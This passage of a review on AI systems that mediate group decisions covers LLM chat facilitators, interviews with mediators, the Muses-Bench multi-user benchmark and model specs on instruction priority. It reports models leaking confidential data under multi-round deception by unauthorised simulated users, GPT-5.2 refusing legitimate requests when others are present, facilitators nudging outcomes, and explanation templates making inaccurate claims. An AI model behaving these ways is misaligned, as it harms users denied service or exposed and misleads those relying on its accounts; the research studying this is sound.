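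Tessler and colleagues first presented their account in April 2025 and published it in January 2026. They name neither critic but address the substance of both objections. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe it. A statement could therefore say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the group an agenda for further discussion. The program's texts are proposals that people can criticise or reject, and live discussion can take place separately, with or without another program.

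This is a good answer to the claim that such a program must hide disagreement. It is a weaker defence of the system people tested, which favoured statements likely to win approval. A statement that names a disagreement can win under that procedure only if people rank it above a more agreeable one. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the designers also treated convergence as evidence of success, so their results cannot show whether convergence was the right aim. Tessler and colleagues partly agree with Palomo Hernández about the choice of values. They say the combination rule could be changed to give minorities more weight, and they leave open who should train and run the system.

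Zaghouani proposes changing what the program looks for. Every statement would have to include a line naming unresolved conflicts of values, and the program would choose the statement with the highest score on

α · endorsement + β · coverage + γ · diversity − δ · erasure.

Coverage measures how well a statement represents the main groups of opinions, diversity does the same for minority opinions, and erasure measures how much important criticism it omits. People would agree on limits for the four weights beforehand, and could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. The proposal is untested, and its measures rely on similarity between texts. "E should see the photo" and "E should not see the photo" score as similar on many such measures, so a statement could score well on coverage while saying the opposite of what somebody wrote. The line about unresolved conflicts doesn't depend on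 these measures and would be easy to add to any mediator.

### Dividing real money with a facilitator in the chat

A program that guides a live conversation lets people reply to each other, which meets one of Palomo Hernández's objections. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested such facilitators at Google DeepMind in November 2025. Groups of three helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, every member privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it with the others by text for five minutes, then divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the actual donations. The 879 places were filled by 846 people, because a few took part twice.

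The first study, with 204 participants, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, each given the same short instructions. The second, with 675, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation styles against having no facilitator. One facilitator summarised people's views and points of agreement. The other, termed "principles-based" in the study, looked for six specific problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and responded to them with a question or prompt. Both were instructed to stay neutral and not to propose allocations of their own.

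#### How the researchers measured agreement

The main measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which researchers usually use to check whether several people classify the same material consistently:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average squared difference between the shares that two members give the same charity. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine shares, regardless of charity. Parisi and colleagues converted alpha to a score of (300α + 100)/4, limited to between 0 and 100. Full agreement scores 100, and an alpha of 0 scores 25. The table shows two invented groups.

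| Alice | Bob | Charlie | Dₒ | Dₑ | α | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 40, 40, 20 | 60, 20, 20 | 133 | 450 | 0.70 | 78 |
| 34, 33, 33 | 33, 34, 33 | 33, 33, 34 | 0.67 | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0 |

In the second group, no two members differ by more than one percentage point, yet the group gets the lowest possible score. Alpha compares people's disagreements with the differences between the charities, and here there are hardly any. The measure therefore penalises groups that are close to an equal split. This weakness probably doesn't explain the study's main result, because a simpler measure of how much closer the members' allocations moved also showed little difference between the conditions.

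#### Little more agreement, but a different split

The table gives averages from the second study. Inequality is the variance in the number of messages per member, and "felt heard" is a rating from 1 to 5 that people gave after each round.

| Facilitator | Agreement before | Agreement after | Gain | Messages by people | Inequality | Felt heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 95.9 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 2.22 | 4.5 |
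| Summarising | 87.6 | 96.1 | 8.5 | 14.0 | 2.39 | 4.4 |
| Principles-based | 87.9 | 95.0 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 2.14 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator increased agreement significantly, but there was little room to do so because at least half the groups without a facilitator reached full agreement. People had the same information about the charities and few opposing interests, whereas Alice, Bob and Charlie each have something to lose. The study therefore shows that facilitation adds little when people would soon agree anyway, but it didn't test facilitation in a serious conflict.

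The facilitators did affect how people divided the money. Compared with groups that talked alone, groups with the principles-based facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less, and those with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. A shift of 5.5 points is substantial, since the average charity in a round received a third of the budget. Both differences had p-values below 0.001, low enough to survive a correction for comparing nine charities under two facilitators. However, Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Discussion also makes the members of a group more alike, so the p-values are too low if the test treated members as independent.

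The transcripts suggest how a neutral summary can influence a decision. The facilitators often repeated a split that one person had mentioned, which made it more prominent and made it seem more official. In one conversation from the first study, one participant gave two animal charities 40 per cent each and a charity for orphans 20 per cent. Another gave the animal charities 50 per cent each, but offered to change. Gemini restated both splits and asked whether there was any reason to give the orphans something. The first participant then offered to raise the animal charities to 50 per cent each, and the orphans ended up with nothing. The participants might have settled on this split anyway, but Gemini made excluding the orphans the default by asking only for reasons to include them.

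For the three friends, a summary could have the same effect. A facilitator that writes "Alice suggests friends of friends, so who should we leave out?" makes her policy the default. The facilitator could reduce this influence by asking each friend for a preferred audience before showing anyone a summary, and by presenting all the proposals in the same form.

#### Why people preferred it

Parisi and colleagues report that participants had a clear and statistically significant preference for facilitated discussion. Those who favoured the summariser mostly praised its recaps, while those who favoured the principles-based facilitator liked its questions. Across both groups, 196 comments mentioned inclusion, for example that the facilitator made sure everybody was heard.

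The measurements do not support that impression. The principles-based facilitator detected uneven participation 277 times and invited quieter members to speak 251 times, but the distribution of messages remained about as unequal as without it. People also reported feeling no more heard after facilitated rounds than after the others. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The description is plausible, but the number of messages is only a rough measure of inclusion, because one message that changes the decision can matter more than several that nobody answers.

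Two of the three rounds in the second study had a facilitator, so people choosing a favourite round at random would have picked a facilitated one two thirds of the time. Many participants preferred to talk without one, and in 239 comments they mentioned that the group already agreed. Participants who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer this (a correlation of −0.32), which suggests that people in real disputes would want a facilitator more.

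The facilitators could also leave people less room to talk. In the first study, Gemini wrote 82 per cent of the words in its conversations and GPT-5 mini wrote 85 per cent, and people preferred both to Haiku, which wrote 65 per cent. The summarising facilitator in the second study still wrote more than half of the words. In a five-minute chat, long messages take up time that people could use to answer each other.

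The study had no human facilitators for comparison. It used small, fast models without extended reasoning, because long pauses would have disrupted the conversation. Stronger models might notice sooner who has been ignored, but they might also influence people more effectively. Each new model therefore needs to be tested again for shifts in allocation, as well as for agreement and satisfaction.

### What professional mediators say

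Professional mediators also have to influence a discussion without deciding its outcome. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 of them, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. The mediators averaged 13.6 years of experience and worked on disputes such as divorces, workplace conflicts and small claims.

The mediators do much of their work before anyone proposes a solution. Seventeen described using open questions to find out why people want what they want. One told a textbook story about two people who both want an orange. One person needs the pulp and the other the rind, so both can have everything they need, but a mediator who heard only their demands would cut the orange in half. Similarly, in a dispute over a photograph, a mediator might discover that Charlie objects only to the beer in his hand and would be satisfied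 if it were cropped out.

Thirteen mediators hold separate meetings with each side, where people can admit things without losing face. The Habermas Machine deals with participants only separately. Tessler and colleagues say this may make people more candid, but acknowledge that participants who never meet have little chance to develop trust or empathy. That loss matters more for friends than for strangers, because friends have to get along after the decision.

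Mediators also define success differently. One said she looks for two people who can go back to a pleasant or neutral relationship, and another described colleagues who settle nothing in writing but let the matter go. Neither the approval of a statement nor Krippendorff's alpha would measure this kind of success. A mediator for friends could ask them a week later whether they still consider the matter settled, much as the 2017 survey of photo conflicts asked people whether they considered theirs resolved.

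Sixteen of the 21 wanted some help from AI during sessions, as long as it didn't disrupt them. One divorce mediator thought a program could tell people their chances in court, which she felt unable to do herself. Another had seen an AI system suggest a settlement figure, which then dominated the negotiation and stalled it. Something similar happened in the charity chats, although there the participants suggested the figures.

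#### Whose values should come first?

The mediators gave conflicting answers about their own priorities. Several held that only the parties can decide, and one said that pushing for an agreement would be "overstepping". But another put fairness above what one of the parties wanted. In a divorce where the husband wanted his wife to end up on the street, this mediator persuaded him to accept fairer terms. A third mediator, Ana, puts her client's own choice above the usual procedure. She sometimes takes cases with signs of domestic violence, which standard practice advises against, if the victim would rather give up some legal advantages than spend years in court.

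A program would need instructions for such cases. Garcia Ayala and colleagues call this the "prioritization challenge". An agent has to put somebody's values first, whether those of the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the institution or the paying client, and any choice will go against somebody. The researchers concluded this from three imagined agents, which nobody has built or tested, rather than hearing it from the mediators.

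One imagined agent displays the zone of possible agreement, the outcomes every side would accept. A lawyer who wants to prolong the dispute makes an extreme demand, and the agent records it like any other position, so the zone appears to shrink. If the mediator tells the agent to ignore the lawyer, the mediator no longer looks neutral. Another imagined agent screens cases for domestic violence and alerts the mediator to stop the process when it detects a high risk. The mediator can override the alert, but following it in the case of Ana, a victim of domestic violence, would put the designers' concern for safety above her decision about how to leave.

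Commercial incentives could determine whom an agent favours without anybody discussing it. Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that a company paid for each agreement has a reason to design an agent that favours whoever can settle fastest. If developers train an agent on mediators' satisfaction ratings, it may learn to support the mediator's judgement over that of the parties. A social network that earns money when people share photos might prefer a mediator that rarely recommends keeping them private.

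A role-neutral agent wouldn't favour whichever of Alice, Bob and Charlie uploaded the photo. But role-neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent should let Charlie accept a compromise that he will obviously regret, or one that he accepts only because the other two are pressing him. One mediator thought a session had gone well until the husband wrote afterwards that his wife was verbally abusive. Such pressure would be even harder for a program to detect from text alone. The agent could at least ask each friend privately whether they are happy with the proposal before it takes effect, and let anyone refuse without giving a reason.

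Garcia Ayala and colleagues conclude that agents would do better with narrower tasks. Instead of deciding whether a case is safe to mediate, an agent could find passages that might indicate coercion and leave the judgement to the mediator. It could also answer questions such as what would happen if one side rejected the terms. This keeps the choice of priorities with a person who can explain and defend it, but three friends who disagree about a photograph will rarely have a professional mediator.

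### Where moral values come in

None of these systems has people rank their values. The Habermas Machine predicts how much Alice will agree with a statement, and that prediction combines everything ELVIRA is meant to separate. If she is likely to reject the statement, the prediction doesn't show whether that is because she would lose viewers she wants or because the statement conflicts with her concern for others. The charity facilitators don't model individual people, and work only from their instructions and the conversation.

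People's values can still influence the program through what they write. If Charlie explains that he wants to keep the photo among close friends because strangers worry him, the program can use his reason without matching it to one of Schwartz's values. It therefore doesn't need ELVIRA's fixed rules about which values an option promotes, and it can consider a value that no standard list contains. However, this approach favours people who express themselves well, and a value that nobody mentions may have no influence.

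The designers' values also shape these systems, because designers decide how strongly the combination rule protects minorities, which statements count as good examples in training, and which questions people may discuss. For the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model generated the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke extremist or offensive answers. In the charity study, the list of six conversational problems implies that people ought to give reasons and respond to each other. These standards are sensible, but they are moral judgements about how groups should behave, and telling a facilitator to be neutral doesn't remove them.

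Predicted agreement may be enough for a single decision, but it has limits when circumstances change. Suppose Bob and Charlie both approve of showing the photo only to close friends. Charlie is worried about strangers, and Bob wants to please Charlie. If the platform later prevents resharing, Charlie's worry largely disappears, and so does Bob's reason for the restriction. An agent would need a record of their reasons, as well as their approval, to detect that it should ask them again. With only their approval, it would keep a restriction that neither of them needs any longer.

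A language model could collect such reasons while it drafts a statement and let each person confirm or correct its interpretation. It is an open question whether this would produce better decisions than predicting agreement alone, since neither the Habermas Machine experiments nor the charity study compared the two.

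## One assistant with several users of unequal authority

A role-neutral agent gives the uploader of a photo no extra say, but a company's assistant can't give everyone equal say. If a director tells it to hold a press release until Monday and an intern tells it to send the release today, it should hold the release, because the director, not the intern, is responsible for that decision.

The two principles can conflict over a single photo. Suppose Alice is a vice-president and Charlie is an intern in her department. Alice tells their shared assistant to put a photo of the whole team on the company website, and Charlie tells it to keep him out of anything public. Alice has authority over the website, but it is much less clear that she has authority over the use of Charlie's image. The assistant therefore needs to know what each person has authority over, as well as how they rank.

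### Why models treat a group as one user

Language models learn from conversations in which every message has a role, usually "system" (standing instructions from whoever set the model up), "user" or "assistant". Yang and colleagues point out that this format has no separate role for a second user. If Alice and Charlie both write to the assistant, the software around the model typically combines their messages into one user message, with a name in front of each. The model has to infer from the text who wants what. Yang and colleagues suspect that it may then favour whoever writes most assertively.

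Training reinforces the habit. Models first learn to imitate one good reply to each conversation. Then people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to give each reply a single number, its reward r. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If three quarters of raters prefer A to B, this formula fits best when A's reward is about 1.1 higher than B's. The reward does not record who the other quarter were, or whether they are the people the reply would affect, and training then pushes the model towards A for everyone.

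This explains why models get little practice at telling users apart, but it doesn't show that they can't. Names in the text carry the same information as separate roles. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of marking the speakers, from ordinary sentences to explicit tags, and found that the choice made little difference to how well models protected confidential data. None of the models they tested offered a separate role for each user, so they could not test whether this would help. If the platform assigned the roles, nobody could claim to be Alice just by typing her name.

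### A weighted sum under two rules

Yang and colleagues describe the shared assistant's task as choosing the action a that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

where Uᵢ is the utility of user i and wᵢ is a priority weight that somebody sets in advance. The assistant may choose only among actions that obey two hard rules, which no gain in utility can outweigh. The precedence rule forbids satisfying a request from someone with less authority at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more. The access rule forbids revealing a user's private information to anyone the company's policy does not authorise.

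The table applies the sum to the team photo, with invented utilities.

| What the assistant does | Alice | Charlie | Sum, equal weights | Sum, Alice counts eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the whole photo | 6 | −10 | −4 | 38 |
| Posts it with Charlie cropped out | 5 | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Posts nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cropping Charlie out has the highest sum in both cases. The whole photo would have a higher sum only if Alice counted more than ten times as much as Charlie. But Alice asked for the whole team, and cropping the photo would satisfy Charlie at her expense. Under the precedence rule, the assistant therefore has to post the whole photo, even though Alice gains one point from this and Charlie loses ten.

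The result depends on whether the two instructions really conflict. If Alice only wants a picture of the team at work, the cropped version may suit her, and the precedence rule would not forbid anything. An assistant should therefore ask her whether that version is enough before applying the rule.

The access rule can make that conversation awkward. Suppose Charlie has told the assistant in confidence that he does not want a former partner to find out where he works. Knowing this would probably change Alice's mind, but the assistant is not allowed to tell her. It could ask Charlie for permission to share the reason, or ask Alice whether a cropped photo would do, though even from that question she could guess that somebody has objected.

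A company could also avoid the problem by giving employees authority over pictures of themselves. Charlie's instruction would then take precedence on whether he appears, and Alice's on everything else about the website. With equal weights and no precedence rule, the same formula describes a role-neutral agent, so it fits either principle and doesn't determine which one to use. Yang and colleagues write that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation or consent, and that people should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They warn that relying on seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power.

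### Muses-Bench: 26 models in an imaginary office

Yang and colleagues built a test called Muses-Bench to measure how well models follow such rules. Its users are invented employees whose authority ranges from 1 for interns to 9 or 10 for chief executives. The test has three tasks.

In the first task, several employees give instructions at once, and the model decides which to accept and then carries them out. Higher authority always wins a conflict, as if Alice's weight were so large that no loss to Charlie could matter. The score for choosing instructions is

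F₁ = 2 × (instructions rightly accepted)/(instructions accepted + instructions it should have accepted).

If four instructions are valid and the model accepts three of them plus one invalid one, it scores 2 × 3/(4 + 4) = 0.75. A separate execution score measures whether the model meets simple requirements, such as a 100-word limit.

In the second task, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database. Each resource has its own list of people who may see it, regardless of rank, so a chief executive may have no access to something a junior employee can read. A privacy score measures whether the model withholds the information from people without permission, and a utility score measures whether it helps those who have it. In many conversations, users without permission try to deceive or pressure the model over several rounds.

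The third task is to schedule a meeting that all the required people can attend. In half the settings, participants reveal their availability only when the model asks. Another language model plays the employees in the second and third tasks.

The table shows seven of the 26 models, with all scores out of 100.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
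| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, had the highest average of the 26 models. Several of the others now have successors: GPT-6 Astra follows GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 follows Claude Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro follows Gemini 3 Pro. Muses-Bench has no results for these successors, and they may not do better on every task. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 for choosing instructions, but GPT-5.2 fell to 57.1 because it left out more than half of the instructions it should have accepted. GPT-5.4 recovered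 only to 74.4.

#### Keeping secrets and answering questions

A model that refused everyone would score 100 for privacy and 0 for utility, so the two scores need to be read together. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed anything it shouldn't, but it often failed to serve authorised users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all of them but leaked something in 36 per cent of conversations. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, which counts against the suggestion from research on bargaining agents that fewer leaks must mean more refusals.

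Models behaved differently when other people were in the conversation. Yang and colleagues repeated the test for four models with only one person speaking. GPT-5.2's utility score rose from 60 to over 99, so it had been refusing legitimate requests largely because other people were present. But it leaked protected details in 32 per cent of conversations when the only speaker lacked permission, compared with none when the others were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, protected information better when the others were absent. Testing an assistant with one user at a time would therefore misrepresent how it treats a team.

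Long conversations are also riskier. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. This is a serious weakness for a salary database, because refusing later requests doesn't undo a leak.

#### How much of the difficulty comes from conflict

Yang and colleagues conclude that conflict between users substantially impairs performance, as most models carried out instructions less accurately when the users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 when the instructions were compatible to 86.8 when they conflicted, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62.

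A control experiment in the same paper makes it less certain that the conflict between instructions lowered accuracy. It gave four models the conflicting cases with only the instructions of the person with the most authority. If the conflict were the problem, accuracy should have risen. It rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and 6 for GPT-4o-mini, the two weaker models, but stayed about the same for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two, the tasks in the conflicting cases were probably just harder. The control did not include the newest models, so the cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop is unknown.

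Spelling out the rules did not reliably help either. When the researchers added a list of each person's identity and authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B improved by 7 points but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6. In another variation, they gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and explained that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of the four models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7 points, apparently because it partly relied on titles. An assistant that relies on titles could side with Alice about Charlie's picture even after the company had given him the final say.

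#### Why scheduling was hardest

Even GLM-5.3 failed to arrange a valid meeting in a fifth of cases. Some models announced an agreement before they had asked everyone, and Llama 3 70B once announced one after a participant had said the time was impossible.

The control experiment supports the claim that several users are harder to serve than one. It kept the same calendars but let a single organiser answer for everyone, and success rose by between 15 and 32 percentage points in all four models. When every participant's availability was known from the start, GPT-5.2 went from 63 to 94 per cent, so keeping track of who had said what was a bigger obstacle than finding a time.

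The absolute scores are less reliable, because they depend on the model that plays the employees. When the researchers replaced that model with a weaker one, Qwen3-30B's success fell from 74 to 46 per cent in the version where the assistant had to question participants. Real colleagues might be more helpful than either simulation, or they might be slow to reply. The office cases seem realistic enough. Three people rated each of 60 sampled cases, and about four in five ratings were 4 or 5 on a five-point plausibility scale.

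#### Obedience rather than fairness

Muses-Bench tests whether a model obeys rules that someone else wrote. In the first task, the correct answer follows from authority and the company's overall aim, regardless of how much a junior employee stands to lose. In the second, it follows from a list of permissions, and in the third, it depends on whether a time works for the required people. Yang and colleagues say they leave the general problem of weighing different people's preferences to future work.

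A perfect score would therefore show that an assistant can be trusted to serve users of unequal authority, but not that it could mediate between friends. If we applied the benchmark's rules to the team photo, posting the whole picture would count as a success.

### A scheduling system that people evaluated

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Collective Decision-Making* (Papachristou, Yang and Hsu, 2025), presented at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, describes a scheduling system that learns each person's preferences from ordinary conversation and proposes options meant to be fair to the whole group. The system acts as a neutral facilitator rather than an assistant that takes orders from the most senior person.

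The difference matters whenever several times are possible. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie can all meet at eight on Monday or at two on Tuesday. Alice slightly prefers Monday, but Charlie would have to get up at five for it. Either time would count as a success in Muses-Bench's scheduling task, because everyone is available. A system that weighs preferences should choose Tuesday and be able to tell Alice why.

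Papachristou and colleagues first ran large simulations in which language models played employees, to see how well the system coordinated them. They then ran a study with human participants to evaluate how well it reasoned and combined preferences. They report that the system reduced coordination effort, made outcomes fairer among members and gave transparent reasons for its recommendations.

Evaluation by people is an advantage over Muses-Bench, where human raters checked only a sample of cases. But the evidence for coordination at scale comes from simulated employees, and judging a recommendation is different from having to attend the meeting. Meeting times are also an easy case for equal treatment, because a director who has to accept a slightly inconvenient hour loses little and can usually change the time. The same facilitator would be harder to justify if the group were deciding whose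 project to cancel.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Companies that make language models publish rules on whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, uses a "chain of command" to reconcile multiple instructions. Instructions from the platform (OpenAI itself) come first, then those from the developer who builds a product with the model, then those from the user.

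This order ranks roles rather than individuals. If the company's software team has set up the assistant with a rule against publishing anyone's picture without consent, that rule comes from the developer and outranks any instruction Alice types in the chat, however senior she is. The order itself doesn't rank Alice and Charlie relative to each other, because both are users. The main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list for the August 2026 edition concern other matters, such as relationships with teenage users and questions based on false premises.

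Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a similar order for Claude models: Anthropic, then operators (the businesses and individuals who build on Claude), then users. Users have some entitlements that operators cannot override, so the order is not a strict hierarchy. Operators can restrict what users may change, or give them more trust, up to the operator's own level. A company could give Alice more trust than Charlie, or tell Claude that each employee decides about their own picture. Either way, the operator has to supply the ranking, and how good the outcome is depends on how carefully it does so.

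Anthropic also distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should act on, from other people, whose interests it should only consider. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. If Alice asks Claude for help with posting the photo and Charlie is not in the conversation, he is one of these other people. Claude should consider his likely embarrassment, but it has no instructions from him to weigh against hers. If both write to the same assistant, he becomes a user too. Charlie's influence therefore depends on whether he was invited into the chat, which is very close to the uploader's advantage that role-neutrality is meant to remove.

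Anthropic also tells Claude to be wary when a message claims authority its sender can't prove and asks for something Claude would not normally do. Claude can be less wary if the message asks for more caution. Applied to a group, this would mean that "Alice says to publish it" needs better proof than "Alice says to keep it private". This makes sense for photographs, since the company can publish them later but cannot make people forget what they have seen. The assistant still shouldn't favor whoever wants the least sharing as a general rule, since that rule caused the worst losses in the Elessar simulations.

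### Permissions in workplace products

Assistants of this kind are already on the market. Anthropic offers Claude inside Slack, a messaging program for teams, and OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes a feature from September 2026 that answers questions about a company's data. Its queries use the permissions of the user's connected account. If Charlie's account cannot open the salary database, the model does not receive the salaries when answering him, so it cannot reveal them to him.

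This is safer than giving a model confidential information and telling it not to reveal it, and Yang and colleagues likewise recommend authorisation checks outside the model. The protection is weaker once the person who asked shares the answer. If Alice asks about salaries and pastes the reply into a channel that Charlie reads, he sees what her permissions allow, even if his own do not. A shared assistant would need to check the permissions of everyone who can read its reply, as well as those of the person who asked.

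Permissions also determine only who may see or change something. Alice may open the team photo and edit the website, so her instruction passes both checks. Charlie's objection does not stop the software unless the company has built it into the permissions.

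## Building an explanation from the decision

An agent that recommends ⟨2, 3⟩ still has to tell Alice why E and F will not see her photo. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who draws on psychological research into explanation, divides this work into finding the causes of a decision and then conveying the ones that a particular listener needs. An agent can do either task well and fail at the other. A printout of all 32 joint actions that ELVIRA considered would make the cause hard for Alice to find, while a friendly sentence about compromise might not include a cause.

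The causes a listener needs to hear depend on what they expected. Miller argues that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Alice wants to know why the agent did not choose ⟨2, 2⟩, and Charlie wants to know why it did not choose ⟨3, 4⟩. They therefore need different contrastive explanations, which explain why the agent chose one option rather than the one the listener wanted. Alice's explanation must address E and F, and Charlie's must address D.

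### How ELVIRA fills in its templates

ELVIRA builds its explanations from templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for names, policies and effects on people's values. It fills the gaps from its own reasoning. Explanations can be general or contrastive, and both kinds start by describing the disagreement. The general form then lists the benefits of the recommended option, while the contrastive form uses the objections (the critical questions answered with "yes") that defeated the listener's own preference. In the final design, people get the general form if the recommendation is what they asked for, and usually the contrastive form if it is not.

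Reworded in plainer English, the general explanation for Alice would be:

> You, Bob and Charlie want different audiences. The best compromise is ⟨2, 3⟩ because it comes as close as possible to what each of you wanted and fits what each of you cares about. You all give up the same amount, everybody keeps their privacy, and you get your way.

The contrastive one would be:

> You, Bob and Charlie want different audiences, and ⟨2, 3⟩ is the best compromise because you all give up the same amount and everybody keeps their privacy. Your own choice, ⟨2, 2⟩, would do neither and would not make the others happy. It would not settle the disagreement, because it could have bad results for the others and you said you could accept a smaller audience.

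Alice could check only some of this.

| Claim | What ELVIRA bases it on | Could Alice check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The others want different audiences | the policies they asked for | yes, by asking them |
| She could live with a smaller audience | her own answer | yes |
| ⟨2, 3⟩ is the best compromise | it has the highest total score on the list | no, she sees neither the scores nor the list |
| They all give up the same amount | nobody asked for ⟨2, 3⟩ | no |
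| Everybody keeps their privacy | ⟨2, 3⟩ is more restrictive than her own policy | only by asking the others about each viewer |
| ⟨2, 2⟩ could have bad results for the others | its total score is lower | no |

The claim about giving up the same amount is ELVIRA's standard wording for an option that promotes openness to change, not a measurement. By ELVIRA's formula and the closeness figures used earlier, ⟨2, 3⟩ gives Alice a third less utility than her ideal audience would, while Bob gives up nothing. The claim about privacy is wrong for Charlie, who wanted to keep D out.

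The warning about bad results for the others is doubtful too. ELVIRA rejects ⟨2, 2⟩ because of its low total, but that total includes Alice's own score, which was −96 with these figures. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from her score rather than from harm to her friends. Bob would gain from ⟨2, 2⟩, since admitting E, who is two links from him with a closeness of 2, raises his utility from 19 to 20. The remark about making the others happy follows from the rule that insisting on one's own policy demotes self-transcendence, not from how the others feel.

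Better wording could remove some of these errors. "E and F will not see the photo, but D, G and I will" is shorter than either template, and Alice could check it against a list of viewers. If Alice then asked about Bob's ⟨1, 3⟩, ELVIRA could use its record of objections to show her what counted against it. Mosca and Such left this kind of dialogue to future work.

### Justifying a result from principles

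An agent can also try to show that its choice follows from principles the listener already accepts. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, do this for decisions based on people's rankings. In their account, a justification is a set of principles and a step-by-step explanation of how the principles lead to the result.

Suppose the three friends want to print one of three photos, a, b or c. Alice ranks them a, b, c, Bob ranks them b, a, c, and Charlie ranks them a, c, b. The case for printing a goes as follows:

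1. Consider Alice and Bob alone. Both prefer a to c, so c should not win.
2. Their rankings are mirror images as far as a and b are concerned. If we swap the two photos and also swap the two people, we get the same rankings back. If the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, a and b must therefore either both win or both lose. Something has to win, so they tie.
3. Now consider Charlie alone. A single voter should get their first choice, so a wins.
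4. If two separate groups have a winner in common, then the winners they share should win when the groups vote together. Alice and Bob's winners are a and b, and Charlie's is a, so a wins.

The principle in step 4 is called reinforcement. Step 2 requires that all voters count alike. The literature calls this requirement anonymity, and it is close to role-neutrality. An office assistant that ranks a director above an intern could not use this justification, because it violates anonymity.

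Boixel and Endriss set three conditions for a justification. Every step must be needed to rule out other results. Every principle must come from a list agreed in advance, and at least one voting rule must satisfy all the principles used, since contradictory principles could justify any result. They prove that under these conditions the same principles can never justify two different results from the same rankings. Different sets of principles can still justify different results, and the friends would then have to argue about which set they find more convincing.

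#### Finding the steps automatically

A program can search for such justifications by looking for a contradiction. It treats the winner under each possible set of rankings, including those of smaller groups such as Alice and Bob alone, as an unknown. Each application of a principle restricts these unknowns. The program then assumes that the result is something other than a. If the restrictions and this assumption can't all be true together, the principles force a to win. The program then looks for a contradictory set of restrictions, including the assumption, that stops being contradictory if any one of them is removed. The restrictions in that set, apart from the assumption, are the explanation.

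The number of unknowns limits this method. With n people and m options, there are

(m! + 1)ⁿ − 1

possible sets of rankings, counting those of every smaller group. Three people and three options give 342. A fourth option raises this to 15,624, and the eight options that ELVIRA may list for three friends would give about 66 trillion. In 2020, finding every minimal justification for one result with three people and three options took between 5 and 30 minutes, and the slowest cases were those where none existed. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022), in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, describe a newer algorithm as efficient enough for decisions of real practical interest.

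Boixel and Endriss tried seven principles on all 216 ways in which three people can rank three options. In 204 cases, one option beats each of the others by a majority, and the principle that such an option should win justifies the result in a single step. Some people may find that principle too close to a voting rule to count as a reason. Without it, the program could still justify the same winner in 168 of the 204 cases. In the other 12 cases, the majorities form a cycle, and the program could justify only a three-way tie, which is correct but doesn't help friends who have to print one photo.

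#### Justified, but not caused

A justification of this kind may be unrelated to how the agent reached its decision. Boixel and Endriss intend this, and imagine an election committee that uses one voting rule but explains the result with principles that voters find more convincing than the rule's own. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), a survey of explanations for collective decisions, notes that several methods also ignore the procedure that produced the result.

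This may be enough for a friend who asks whether the result is fair, but it doesn't help somebody who suspects a mistake. If ELVIRA had printed photo a because it misread Bob's value order, the four steps above would still be valid, and Bob would not discover the error. An agent that uses both kinds of explanation should label them, for example as "how I chose" and "why this is a fair result".

### What changes when the listener is one of several

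A member of a group often doesn't know what the agent was aiming for, because that depends on what other people want, whereas someone refused a loan by a bank's software can assume that it was trying to predict repayment. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) argues that explanations for groups therefore have to take account of fairness, envy and privacy.

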